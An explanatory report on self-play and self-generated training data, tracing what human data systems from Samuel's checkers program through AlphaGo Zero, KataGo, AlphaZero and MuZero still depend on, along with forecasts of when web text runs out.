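# Self-play and self-generated training data: what they replace and what they still need

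## The parts of a training set and who supplies them

Self-play trains a machine-learning system on interactions between copies or roles of one model, which act as each other's opponents or partners, or set each other tasks. It is one of several methods that use self-generated data, meaning training examples produced by the model being trained or an earlier version of it. Researchers first used these methods in board games and later in mathematics, programming and the general training of language models. Much of their appeal comes from the dataset bottleneck, this report's term for the delay while people collect, write or label the data that many methods need before they can start.

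How much of that delay self-generated data removes depends on which data it replaces. A learning system needs tasks, such as board positions to play from or questions to answer, and judgements, such as labels, scores or an answer key. It may also need demonstrations of how to do the tasks well, such as an expert's moves or a worked solution. If it takes actions, it also needs an environment that responds to them. A single dataset often combines several of these parts. For example, a file of exam questions with model answers contains tasks, demonstrations and judgements, and a method that makes the model answers unnecessary may still depend on the questions and the answer key. Assessing a claim that a system learns "without human data" therefore requires finding out who or what supplies each of the four parts.

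### Basic terms

In supervised learning, the system receives inputs together with the correct outputs and adjusts itself until it reproduces those outputs. For example, a network can learn from Go positions paired with the moves strong players made. In reinforcement learning, the system acts without being shown the correct action, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high reward. A Go program might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing during the game. Reinforcement learning can therefore work without demonstrations, but the Go program has to evaluate some 150 moves from a single number at the end of the game.

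A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action. In modern systems it is a neural network. In a Go position it might put 40% on one point, 15% on another and almost nothing on the rest. A value function estimates how well things will turn out from a position, for example that Black wins seven times in ten. The value of a position s under a policy p is the average final result z when both sides choose their moves with p from s onwards, or v(s) = E[z | s, p]. A program uses the policy to narrow down which moves to consider, and the value function lets it judge a position without playing every line to the end.

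A simulator is a program that computes what happens after each action, so a model can gain experience without acting in the real world. A backgammon simulator, for example, rolls the dice, applies the move and reports the new board. Given a simulator, self-play needs only one network, which picks the moves for both sides. A verifier is a procedure outside the trained model that decides whether an answer is correct, such as a script that compares a final number with an answer key. In a board game, the rules determine which positions can arise, what each move does and who wins, so demonstrations are the only part of the training set that the rules do not provide.

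Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large corpus. A token is a piece of text, on average about 0.8 of an English word. After "The capital of France is", for example, the model should give a high probability to "Paris". The corpus provides both tasks and demonstrations, since each stretch of text is a task and the token that follows is the demonstration. A base model is a model that has been pretrained but not yet trained further for particular behaviour. Given a question, it may well continue with a list of similar questions, because text on the web often does.

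### Two early programs

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, published by Arthur Samuel in 1959, describes a program for the IBM 704 computer that played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Beta kept its scoring formula fixed for a whole game, while Alpha adjusted the weights in its own after each move so that its score for a position came closer to the score it got by looking several moves ahead. If Alpha won, Beta took over its formula, though a later version required a majority of wins. The program thus made its own positions and most of its own judgements, and after 28 games it was described as "a better-than-average player". Samuel supplied the rules and a list of 38 terms for describing a position, from which the program chose 16 at a time. He also fixed one further term, the advantage in pieces, which the program could not alter. Samuel noted that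 without this term, a formula that only had to agree with its own later scores could do so perfectly by counting the squares on the board, which never changes. In a separate set of experiments, the program stored positions with their scores, about 53,000 of them by the time he wrote. For these, Samuel added a "sense of direction" that made the program prefer quicker wins, and he chose the scoring formula by checking how well candidates agreed with moves from published master games.

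*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a backgammon program that learned by playing against itself. A neural network with random initial weights chose the moves for both sides. After every move, the training rule shifted the network's earlier estimate of the outcome, Y(t), towards its next estimate, Y(t+1). At the end of the game, the actual result took the place of the next estimate, which tied the estimates to real wins and losses. Play was very poor at first, and games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 between people. Yet after 200,000 games, a network that received only the number of checkers at each location played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from a database of expert games. Self-play had replaced the expert games, but the strongest versions still used hand-made features that Tesauro had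 designed for Neurogammon, a 1970s formula for doubling the stakes and, from version 2.0, a short lookahead search. With these additions, version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. The dice also helped by leading the program into varied positions and ensuring that even random play came to an end.

### AlphaGo's debt to human players

AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, became the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap when it defeated the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. Its training began with human games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes four networks or simpler policies behind the program, two of which learned from these human examples.

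| Component | Its job | What it learned from | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network | Suggests moves to the search | 28.4 million positions, each with the move the player chose | Human games on the KGS Go server |
| Rollout policy | Plays positions out to the end very fast | 8 million positions with moves | Human games on the Tygem server |
| Reinforcement-learning policy | Plays the games that train the value network | About 1.28 million games | Self-play, starting from the weights of the policy network |
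| Value network | Predicts the winner | More than 30 million positions, each from a different game | Self-play |

The KGS collection held 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan on the server, and the team set aside the first million positions as a test set. On this test set, the policy network predicted the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system from another group. Of the four parts, the human games supplied the tasks (the positions) and the demonstrations (the moves). The rules of Go, which the team had programmed, supplied the environment and determined who had won.

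The team also tried to take judgements from the human games, but the games provided too few results. Their 29 million positions came with only 160,000 results, because all the positions in a game share one outcome. A value network trained on them memorised the games, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. Training on positions from more than 30 million separate self-play games changed these errors to 0.226 and 0.234. No server could have provided that many independent results from strong players, but a computer could generate the self-play games without human players.

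Human play still influenced AlphaGo after reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning policy started as a copy of the network that imitated people, and came to beat that network in more than 80% of their games. But AlphaGo's search worked better when the weaker, imitative network suggested moves. Silver and colleagues tentatively attributed this to people considering a range of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games.

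### Why look for a way round human data

AlphaGo's human data was cheap because players had already produced it for their own enjoyment and the servers had the records. In most other fields, somebody has to be paid to write the examples. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised in 2024) estimates what it would take to produce language models' training text this way. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would write about 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars. That is the same order of magnitude of text as Common Crawl, the open archive of web pages behind most public training sets. Villalobos and colleagues think paying people can make sense for small amounts of special material, but hardly for pretraining.

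A second worry is that imitation alone may hold a system at the level of the people it imitates. A network trained to predict expert moves is rewarded for repeating the experts' mistakes, because nothing in the training signal distinguishes good habits from bad ones. Tesauro reports that for about thirty years nearly all backgammon experts played the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 with a risky move called slotting. TD-Gammon's analysis, published in 1992, rated a different move higher, a few top players tried it with success, and slotting nearly disappeared from tournaments. A program trained to imitate the experts of 1990 would have learned to slot. Systems that combine imitation with other methods can exceed the players they imitate. AlphaGo combined an imitative network with search and self-play, and became much stronger than the KGS players whose games it had learned from.

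The third reason is that the supply of human text is finite. Villalobos and colleagues multiply the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, by the average amount of plain text on a page, which gives roughly 510 trillion tokens (95% interval: 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion). They then adjust downward for quality, since evidence suggests only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web data is worth training on, and upward because a model can usefully train on the same text several times. In their summary of the revised paper, Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimate the resulting effective stock at around 300 trillion tokens (90% interval: 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion).

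The largest training sets of 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Four more years at that pace turn 10 trillion into some 330 trillion. The paper averages this extrapolation with a second projection based on computing power. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and earlier research had found that the best use of a fixed computing budget is about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting N = D/20 gives a budget of C = 6D²/20, so D = √(20C/6). A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would then need about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the whole stock. Projected demand reaches the stock in 2028 in the median case, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. This happens sooner if developers train smaller models on more than 20 tokens per parameter, as many do because smaller models are cheaper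 to run.

These dates come from a 2024 forecast that revised an earlier one. The original, *Will we run out of ML data?*, from the research organisation now called Epoch AI, expected high-quality language data to run out before 2026. Two findings pushed the date back. Carefully filtered web text turned out to be at least as good for training as books and scientific papers, which multiplied the usable stock by five, and models turned out to tolerate repeated passes over the same data, which multiplied it again by two to five. Others say the supply has already run out. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* quotes Elon Musk to that effect, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, on "peak data", but rejects this framing because almost all of these models have drawn on the public web. Epoch AI's later *AI in 2030* says that finding enough data for the largest runs of 2030 may be hard,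 but that synthetic data and data from images, sound and video should make up the difference.

The gap between the growth of web text and the growth of training sets matters more than the exact year the text runs out. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that web text was growing by between 0% and 10% a year, while training sets were more than doubling. At that pace, a stock ten times larger would run out less than three years later. They estimated that private messages and closed social platforms would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, if companies could lawfully use them at all.

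Generated text has no such limit on volume. OpenAI's models alone reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year, close to Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of all the high-quality words in Common Crawl. But there are few ways to tell which of those words are worth learning from. When Villalobos and colleagues revised their paper, most of the evidence for training on generated data came from games, mathematics and programming, where outputs are relatively easy to check. They left open whether the benefit would carry over to ordinary language.

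## How expert iteration and AlphaGo Zero generate their own data

A Go program trained without human games still needs examples of good moves, and expert iteration gets them from a search. A neural network can suggest a move almost instantly, but it usually finds a better one when a slower search uses it to look ahead. The network then trains on the search results until it can suggest such moves without looking ahead, and the improved network makes the next search stronger. Researchers at University College London published this method for the board game Hex in 2017. DeepMind, which had developed it independently, published it for Go the same year, in AlphaGo Zero.

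### Monte Carlo tree search

Both programs used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a lookahead procedure that explores promising moves by repeated simulation and counts how often it tried each one. The search builds a tree with the current position at its root, and each branch is a move that leads to a new position. No computer could hold every continuation of a Go game, so the search adds one position at a time and needs a rule for choosing which to add next.

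For each move a in a position s, the program stores four numbers. P(s, a) is the probability that the network gave the move, and N(s, a) counts the simulations that have passed through it. W(s, a) is the total of the values those simulations returned, and Q(s, a) = W(s, a)/N(s, a) is their average. In AlphaGo Zero's version of MCTS, one simulation runs as follows:

1. Select: starting at the root, the program follows the move with the highest Q + U, and repeats this in each new position until it reaches the edge of the tree.
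2. Expand: it adds the position it has reached to the tree, with a count of zero for every legal move.
3. Evaluate: it runs the network once on this position. The network returns a probability for each move, which becomes P, and a value v between −1 (a sure loss) and +1 (a sure win).
4. Back up: it returns along the path to the root, adding 1 to N and v to W for every move on the way. The sign of v flips from one move to the next, because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

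The term U is a bonus for moves that look plausible but have had few visits:

U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

The sum runs over all moves b in the position, and c is a constant that controls how widely the search explores. Early on, U dominates, so the search mostly simulates moves to which the network gives a high probability. Each visit to a move reduces its U, so later the search keeps returning to a move only if its average value Q is high.

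Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Simulations through them return average values of 0.21, 0.25 and 0.18, and c is 1. After 1,600 simulations, the moves have roughly 400, 1,100 and 100 visits. Their bonuses are then 0.050, 0.011 and 0.079, so Q + U is about 0.26 for all three. The sums are nearly equal because any move with a higher sum would receive the next simulations, which would lower its bonus. B gets the most visits because its average value is slightly higher, even though the network gave A the highest probability.

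The program picks its move by visit count because a move with three visits can have a high average value by luck, but it only gets a thousand visits if that average stays high. The network also learns to imitate the visit counts.

### The expert iteration loop

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) call the network the apprentice and the search the expert. Unlike ordinary imitation learning, which needs an expert that is already good, expert iteration can start from a poor one because it rebuilds the expert after every round of imitation.

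In each round, the current apprentice plays games against itself, and the program samples positions from those games. The expert searches each position and records a target, such as the share of visits each move received. A new apprentice then trains on the pairs of positions and targets. The program rebuilds the expert by putting the new apprentice inside the search, where it steers the simulations towards better moves.

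The search works out one position at a time, and nothing it finds carries over to other positions, so the network has to generalise from the results. Progress in each round depends on how far the expert is ahead of the apprentice and how much of that lead the new apprentice learns. Once the search no longer improves on the network, further rounds give the network nothing new to learn.

Anthony, Tian and Barber tested the method on Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells. One player tries to connect the north edge to the south and the other the west to the east, and exactly one of them can succeed. The researchers used a 9×9 board and began with plain MCTS, without a network. It ran 10,000 simulations per move and judged positions by playing random moves to the end of the game.

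They first asked what the apprentice should copy. From 100,000 positions, each from a different game, they trained one network to predict the move the search chose and another to predict the share of visits each move received. The two networks predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the one trained on visit shares was 50 ± 13 Elo stronger. Elo is a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, and a 50-point lead about 57%. Anthony and colleagues attribute the gain to how training penalises mistakes. If the search divides its visits almost evenly between two moves, confusing them does little harm, and training on visit shares penalises the confusion only lightly, whereas training on the chosen move alone counts the other move as simply wrong.

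Three more batches of 100,000 positions, taken from the apprentice's own games, added another 120 Elo. The network now won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from, without looking ahead. When the researchers put this network inside the search, it won 97% of its games against the plain search. Running the network made the search take twice as long, but the extra time cannot account for much of the gain, since a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against the original. Both the 50 Elo and the 97% come from this preparatory stage, before the loop began to repeat.

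Anthony and colleagues compared the repeated loop with REINFORCE, the search-free reinforcement-learning method that AlphaGo had used after imitating human players. Starting from the same network, expert iteration learned stronger policies faster and varied little over five training runs. They suggest that considering several replies to each move during search makes expert iteration less prone to learning tricks that work only against the current opponent. Keeping the targets from earlier rounds, rather than building a new dataset each time, also helped substantially.

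After a longer training run that added a value network, the expert iteration program played MoHex 1.0. Versions of MoHex had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Games Olympiad since 2009, helped by a hand-made theorem prover that removes provably inferior moves from the search. Expert iteration won 75.3% of games when both programs used 10,000 simulations per move, 59.3% when MoHex had 100,000, and 55.6% when MoHex had four seconds per move. MoHex 2.0, which was about 250 Elo stronger on an 11×11 board, was not available for the comparison. The games were played on a 9×9 board, and the results may not carry over to the 11×11 and 13×13 boards used in tournaments.

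Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Gradient Search*, later beat MoHex 2.0 on the 9×9 board with a search that builds no tree, so the expert need not be MCTS. They also found that MCTS with 800 simulations was 481 Elo stronger than the bare network early in a training run, 244 halfway through and 171 at the end. Each figure has its own scale, so they are only roughly comparable, but the shrinking lead fits an apprentice that gradually learns what it can from the search. Training with weaker search methods also produced weaker networks, and the differences compounded as training went on.

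### AlphaGo Zero's loop and loss

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a program with a single network f and weights θ. Given a position s, the network returns both a set of move probabilities and a value, (p, v) = f(s). It starts with random weights. The program then plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. For every position it stores the triple (s, π, z), where π holds the shares of visits from the search and z is the result of the game for the player to move, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

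l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second, the policy loss, is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the visit shares. The third penalises large weights, which helps prevent the network from memorising its data. The constant c in this term is unrelated to the one in the search.

AlphaGo Zero ran three processes in parallel. The first used the best network so far to generate 25,000 self-play games per iteration. The second trained the newest network on batches of 2,048 positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 batches, the third played the newest network against the best one for 400 games, and the newest replaced the best if it won more than 55% of them.

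A program that always played its top-ranked move would keep producing much the same game. AlphaGo Zero therefore chose each of its first 30 moves at random, in proportion to how often the search had visited it. After that, it played the most visited move. It also mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities at the root of the search, so that the search might try any legal move.

Anthony and colleagues kept one position per game, because positions from the same game resemble each other, whereas AlphaGo Zero kept them all. Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2020), in *Manipulating the Distributions of Experience used for Self-Play Learning in Expert Iteration*, presume that the extra data helped more than the similarity between positions hurt. They point out that keeping every position gives long games more influence than short ones. They tested a correction for this, along with two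 other changes to the mix of training data, in fourteen board games. Early training improved a great deal in some games, though the average gain was small.

### One position worked through

In the example with moves A, B and C, the network's probabilities were p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the search made 400, 1,100 and 100 visits. Dividing by 1,600 gives the target π = (0.25, 0.6875, 0.0625). With natural logarithms, the policy loss is

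−(0.25 · log 0.5 + 0.6875 · log 0.3 + 0.0625 · log 0.2) ≈ 0.17 + 0.83 + 0.10 = 1.10

The lowest possible loss for this target is 0.78, when p equals π. A training step changes the network's score for each move in proportion to π − p, which is −0.25 for A, +0.39 for B and −0.14 for C. The next time a similar position comes up, the network will give B a higher probability, and the search can use its simulations to explore what happens after B.

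If the network had valued the position at v = 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, the value term would be (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If that player lost, it would be (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44.

The target is usually better than the network's first answer because it draws on 1,600 simulations, most of which evaluate positions further into the game. If the opponent has a strong reply to A, the network may miss it when it evaluates only the current position. The search plays out the reply and reaches positions with poor values, which lower A's average. When a line reaches the end of the game, the search uses the score under the rules instead of the network's estimate. The search can still be wrong, for instance if the network misjudges most of the positions that follow B. Even the finished program was much stronger with search, with an Elo rating of 5,185 compared with 3,055 without it.

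The search relies on the value estimate, so the estimate needs a separate check. If the network learned its values only from the search's averages, the two could agree while both were wrong. Samuel's fixed term for the piece advantage guarded against the same problem in checkers. AlphaGo Zero instead trains the value estimate on the result of the game. If a player wins 70% of the games that pass through a position, the average of (z − v)² is smallest at v = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is the true average result. A network that overrates B will steer the program into positions that it then loses, and those losses enter the training data.

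To save computing time, AlphaGo Zero resigned games it rated as lost, so the network's own estimate replaced the actual result. To limit mistaken resignations, the team played 10% of the games to the end and set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations gave up a game the program could have won. What z can correct is also limited because it records who wins when the current program plays itself, and a stronger player might get a different result from the same position.

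Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that the program still had: the complete rules, an input in the shape of the 19×19 board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing important. In training, the program used Tromp-Taylor scoring, a version of the rules that gives every final position a score. Human scoring systems are not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries, as can happen between beginners or random players.

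### The two training runs

The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero's rating passed that of AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, with two hours of thinking time for each program. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games.

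In their 2017 blog post *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis credited the program's strength mainly to its new algorithm. But we cannot tell from its 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee how much human data had held the older program back, because the network had also changed. To measure the effect of that change, Silver and colleagues trained old and new network designs on the same self-play games. A more modern type of network added over 600 Elo, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. In the final tournament, AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 Elo ahead of AlphaGo Lee.

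A closer comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. Master used the same learning algorithm, search and type of network as AlphaGo Zero, but its training started from human games. It also kept AlphaGo Lee's hand-made input features and its rollouts, the fast games played to the end to help judge a position. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185, compared with Master's 4,858, and it won their match by 89 games to 11. Starting from human games evidently did not prevent Master from reaching superhuman strength. Because the programs differed in three ways, it is unclear whether the human games, the features or the rollouts made Master weaker.

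### The same network trained on human games

For a more direct test, Silver and colleagues took the 20-block architecture from the three-day run and trained it on the KGS games, the amateur collection that AlphaGo's policy network had learned from. This human-trained network's first choice matched the move a professional had played 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network and 51.3% for the deeper network from the 40-day run. But when each network guided a search, the self-play program was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. The self-play network also predicted the winners of the professional games better, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

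So a network can match human moves more often and still play worse, which makes agreement with experts a poor measure of strength. Through self-play, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later came to prefer variants that professionals had not known. But it was slow to learn ladders, long chains of forced captures that human beginners learn in their first lessons.

The test does not show that human games are useless as a starting point. The human-trained network was stronger at first, and the team did not go on to improve it by self-play. The two sets of data also differed in other ways. Self-play produced about thirty times as many games as the KGS collection held, and its targets gave a share of visits for every move, while a human record gives only the move played. The Hex experiments suggest that this extra detail helps by itself. The self-play data also improved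 as the player did, while the KGS games stayed at the level of strong amateurs. Any of these differences could have contributed to the result.

### The price in compute

Silver and colleagues conclude that learning without human games takes "just a few more hours" than learning from them. That comparison measures elapsed time and reveals little about the computation required, since the human games already existed and AlphaGo Zero had to generate its own. At 0.4 seconds a move and some 150 moves a game, 4.9 million games would take about nine years if played one after another. To finish in three days, the system must have had more than 1,100 games in progress at once. Scientific American reported that training involved four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, but the four-TPU machine was the one the program used to play its matches. Silver and colleagues do not report how many machines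 generated the training games.

Better figures for computation exist for later systems. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) puts the main Go run of AlphaZero, DeepMind's more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, at about 41 TPU-years, equivalent to one TPU chip running for 41 years. Facebook's replication, ELF OpenGo, used 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. Wu's program, KataGo, used about 27 GPUs of the same type for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years, which Wu estimates is about a fiftieth of ELF's computation. KataGo also started from random play without human games, and it won between 60% and 64% of its games in three matches against ELF.

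To find out where the savings came from, Wu repeated the first two days of training with one technique removed at a time.

| Technique | What it does | Slowdown without it |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the length of the search | Searches deeply on some turns and briefly on the rest | 1.37× |
| Forced visits and pruning | Makes the search try unlikely moves, then removes the wasted visits from the target | 1.25× |
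| Global pooling | Lets each part of the network use information from the whole board | 1.60× |
| Predicting the reply | Trains the network to predict the opponent's next move as well | 1.30× |
| Ownership and score | Trains the network to predict who ends up with each point, and the final margin | 1.65× |
| Go-specific features and shortcuts | Supplies facts such as ladders as input, and ends finished games sooner | 1.55× |

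Varying the search length resolves a conflict between training the value estimate and training the policy. A game yields a visit target for the policy on every searched turn but only one result for the value estimate, so the value estimate benefits from many quick games. The policy needs long searches, because a short one rarely departs far from the network's first choice. KataGo at first used 600 simulations on a random quarter of turns and 100 on the others, and kept only the 600-simulation turns as training data. This averages 225 simulations per turn, so the same computation yields about 2.7 times as many game results and two-thirds as many visit targets as using 600 throughout.

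The ownership and score targets let the network learn more from each finished game. If a player loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone shows only that it made a mistake somewhere, while the ownership of each point shows that the mistake was in the corner. No human has to provide these extra labels, because the rules determine them when the game ends. The Go-specific features, by contrast, are human knowledge. They include ladders, which AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn, and they make training about one and a half times as fast.

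Multiplied together, the six factors give a speed-up of about 9, well short of 50. Wu suspects that the short test runs understate several of the techniques, because their benefits were still growing after two days, and he attributes some of the remaining difference to engineering. According to Jane Street, the company where he worked, major bug fixes and minor optimisations allowed the 19-day run to overtake an earlier week-long run in little more than three days.

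KataGo's strength also has gaps. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, from 2022, describes programs trained specifically to exploit it, which succeeded.

It is less clear how far these efficiency gains extend beyond Go. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) tested KataGo's methods for varying the positions from which self-play starts. These methods, which are not among the six above, made AlphaZero only marginally more efficient at Connect Four. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) takes KataGo as its closest model but cautions that one way of dividing computation between finishing games and searching positions deeply may suit Go but not chess.

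## Which games can be learned without human play

AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games because a board game provides almost everything else a learning system needs. The rules are exact, and a computer applies them so quickly that it can play a whole game in seconds. The program can then reset the board as often as needed without damaging anything. Nobody disputes who won. A robot learning to cook has none of these advantages. Nobody can write down exactly how an egg behaves, each attempt takes minutes and uses up ingredients, someone has to clean the pan, and people disagree about whether an omelette is good.

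Later programs applied self-play to games that lack some of these advantages or have more than two players, and for several of these games they used human knowledge again.

### AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go

In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) tested how much of AlphaGo Zero's method was specific to Go. They trained their program, AlphaZero, on Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own), using a separate network for each game and starting each from random weights. The search, the loss, the network architecture and nearly all the settings were the same for each game. Only the amount of random noise in the search and the schedule for the size of the training steps differed.

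AlphaZero is a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, without some of the parts that relied on Go. AlphaGo Zero turned each position into eight by rotating and reflecting the board, which does not work in chess because pawns only move forwards. It also treated every game as a win or a loss, whereas AlphaZero predicts the average result, with a draw counting as 0. AlphaZero also drops the 400-game test that a new network had to pass before it could generate data, and always uses the latest network.

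*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), a preprint from the same team, explains why chess and shogi looked like a worse fit for the network than Go. This type of network detects the same local patterns everywhere on the board. That suits Go, where a stone follows the same rules at every point. It suits chess less well, because a pawn may advance two squares only from its starting rank and a queen can cross the board in one move.

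AlphaZero beat the leading specialised programs. In 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against Elmo, the 2017 champion, and 61% of its Go games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. Stockfish evaluated positions using hand-made terms for features such as king safety and pawn structure, and could draw on a book of openings and tables of solved endgames. AlphaZero used none of these, and during training it came to play the most popular human openings by itself.

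People still had to write out the rules of each game and put positions and moves into a form the network could use. The network reads a position as a stack of planes, which are grids the size of the board. One plane might mark the squares that hold the player's own pawns.

| Written for each game | Go | Chess | Shogi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input planes | 17 | 119 | 362 |
| Information besides the pieces on the board | Whose turn it is | Turn, repetitions, castling rights, move count, moves without progress | Turn, repetitions, captured pieces, move count |
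| Moves the network can output | 362 | 4,672 | 11,259 |
| Noise setting | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Result of a game that runs too long | Scored by Tromp-Taylor rules | Draw | Draw |

Nearly everything in the table restates the rules, except the length limits and the noise setting, which depends on the typical number of legal moves. The exact encoding seems to matter little. According to the preprint, when the team replaced the grid of chess and shogi moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower and the final result was almost identical.

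Generating the self-play games took about 5,000 TPUs, while training the networks took only 16 newer ones. Training used 44 million games for chess and 24 million for shogi, according to the preprint.

### MuZero and the simulator inside the search

AlphaZero needs the rules of a game to choose its moves as well as to play them. Before each training move it runs 800 simulations, and in each one it applies the rules to work out positions that may never occur in the real game. Such simulation is often impossible outside board games, because a program can take an action and see what happens but cannot go back and try others.

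MuZero, also from DeepMind, replaces this use of the rules with a model it learns from its own games. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions:

1. The representation function turns recent observations, such as board positions or frames of a video game, into a set of numbers, the hidden state.
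2. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move, and returns the next hidden state and the reward it expects for the move.
3. The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position.

The search works much as before, except that the dynamics function takes the place of the rules. To train the model, the program picks a position from a recorded game and feeds in the five moves that actually followed. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the real one, the predicted value with the eventual result (or, in Atari games, a shorter-term estimate), and the predicted move probabilities with the visit shares from the search at that point. The loss adds up the errors:

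l = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + c‖θ‖²

The sum covers the starting position and the next five steps. The hidden state only has to support the three predictions, so the loss doesn't require it to look like a board.

Schrittwieser and colleagues list three places where AlphaZero's search uses the rules: to find the next position, to rule out illegal moves, and to recognise that a game has ended. MuZero's learned model replaces all three inside the search tree. At the root, however, the program still gets the list of legal moves from the real game, which also provides the new position after each move and, eventually, the result. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe MuZero as working without knowledge of the rules, which is true of its planning, but its training still depends on an environment that applies those rules correctly millions of times.

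MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a smaller network. It also learned 57 Atari video games, which AlphaZero was not designed to play. On a scale where 0% is the score from random play and 100% is a human tester's score, MuZero's median was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier system. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the games.

MuZero trained on 20 billion frames per Atari game, which is more than ten years of play at 60 frames a second. That much play is practical with an emulator but not with a physical robot. A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, searched positions from old games again with the newest network, which produced new training targets without more play. With 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play, it reached a median human-normalized score of 731%, compared with 431% for the best earlier system trained on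 the same number of frames.

MuZero's learned model also has limits. In Go, MuZero kept improving when it searched for up to 10 seconds a move, a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, the benefit of more search levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate than in Go.

### Why self-play has a sound target in two-player games

A program that trains only against itself gets better at beating itself, and it is not obvious why this should help against anyone else. In two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the reason is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Let p be the first player's strategy, which may involve chance, let q be the second player's, and let u(p, q) be the first player's average payoff. In any finite game of this kind,

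max over p of min over q of u(p, q) = min over q of max over p of u(p, q) = v

On the left, the first player commits to a strategy and the second picks the most damaging reply. The right side reverses these roles. Both sides equal v, the value of the game, so a player with an optimal strategy loses nothing by revealing it.

Self-play may reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither copy could do better by changing only its own strategy. Each copy then secures at least its side of v against any opponent, including people it has never played. In a game that treats both players alike, v is 0, so the program at least breaks even on average. This target does not depend on how people play, so it can be defined without human games.

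A strategy that guarantees breaking even can still fail to exploit a weak opponent. Someone who plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each will only break even on average, even against an opponent who always plays rock. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program meant to take advantage of such weaknesses. It trained against past versions of itself and a league of strong opponents, but its designers also wrote opponents with deliberate flaws, such as playing too aggressively or too cautiously.

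Rock-paper-scissors also shows how self-play can fail to make progress. Suppose each new version learns only to beat the latest one. If the first version plays rock, the second learns paper, the third learns scissors and the fourth learns rock again. The fourth version is identical to the first, but the training curve looks excellent because each new version beats the previous one in every game.

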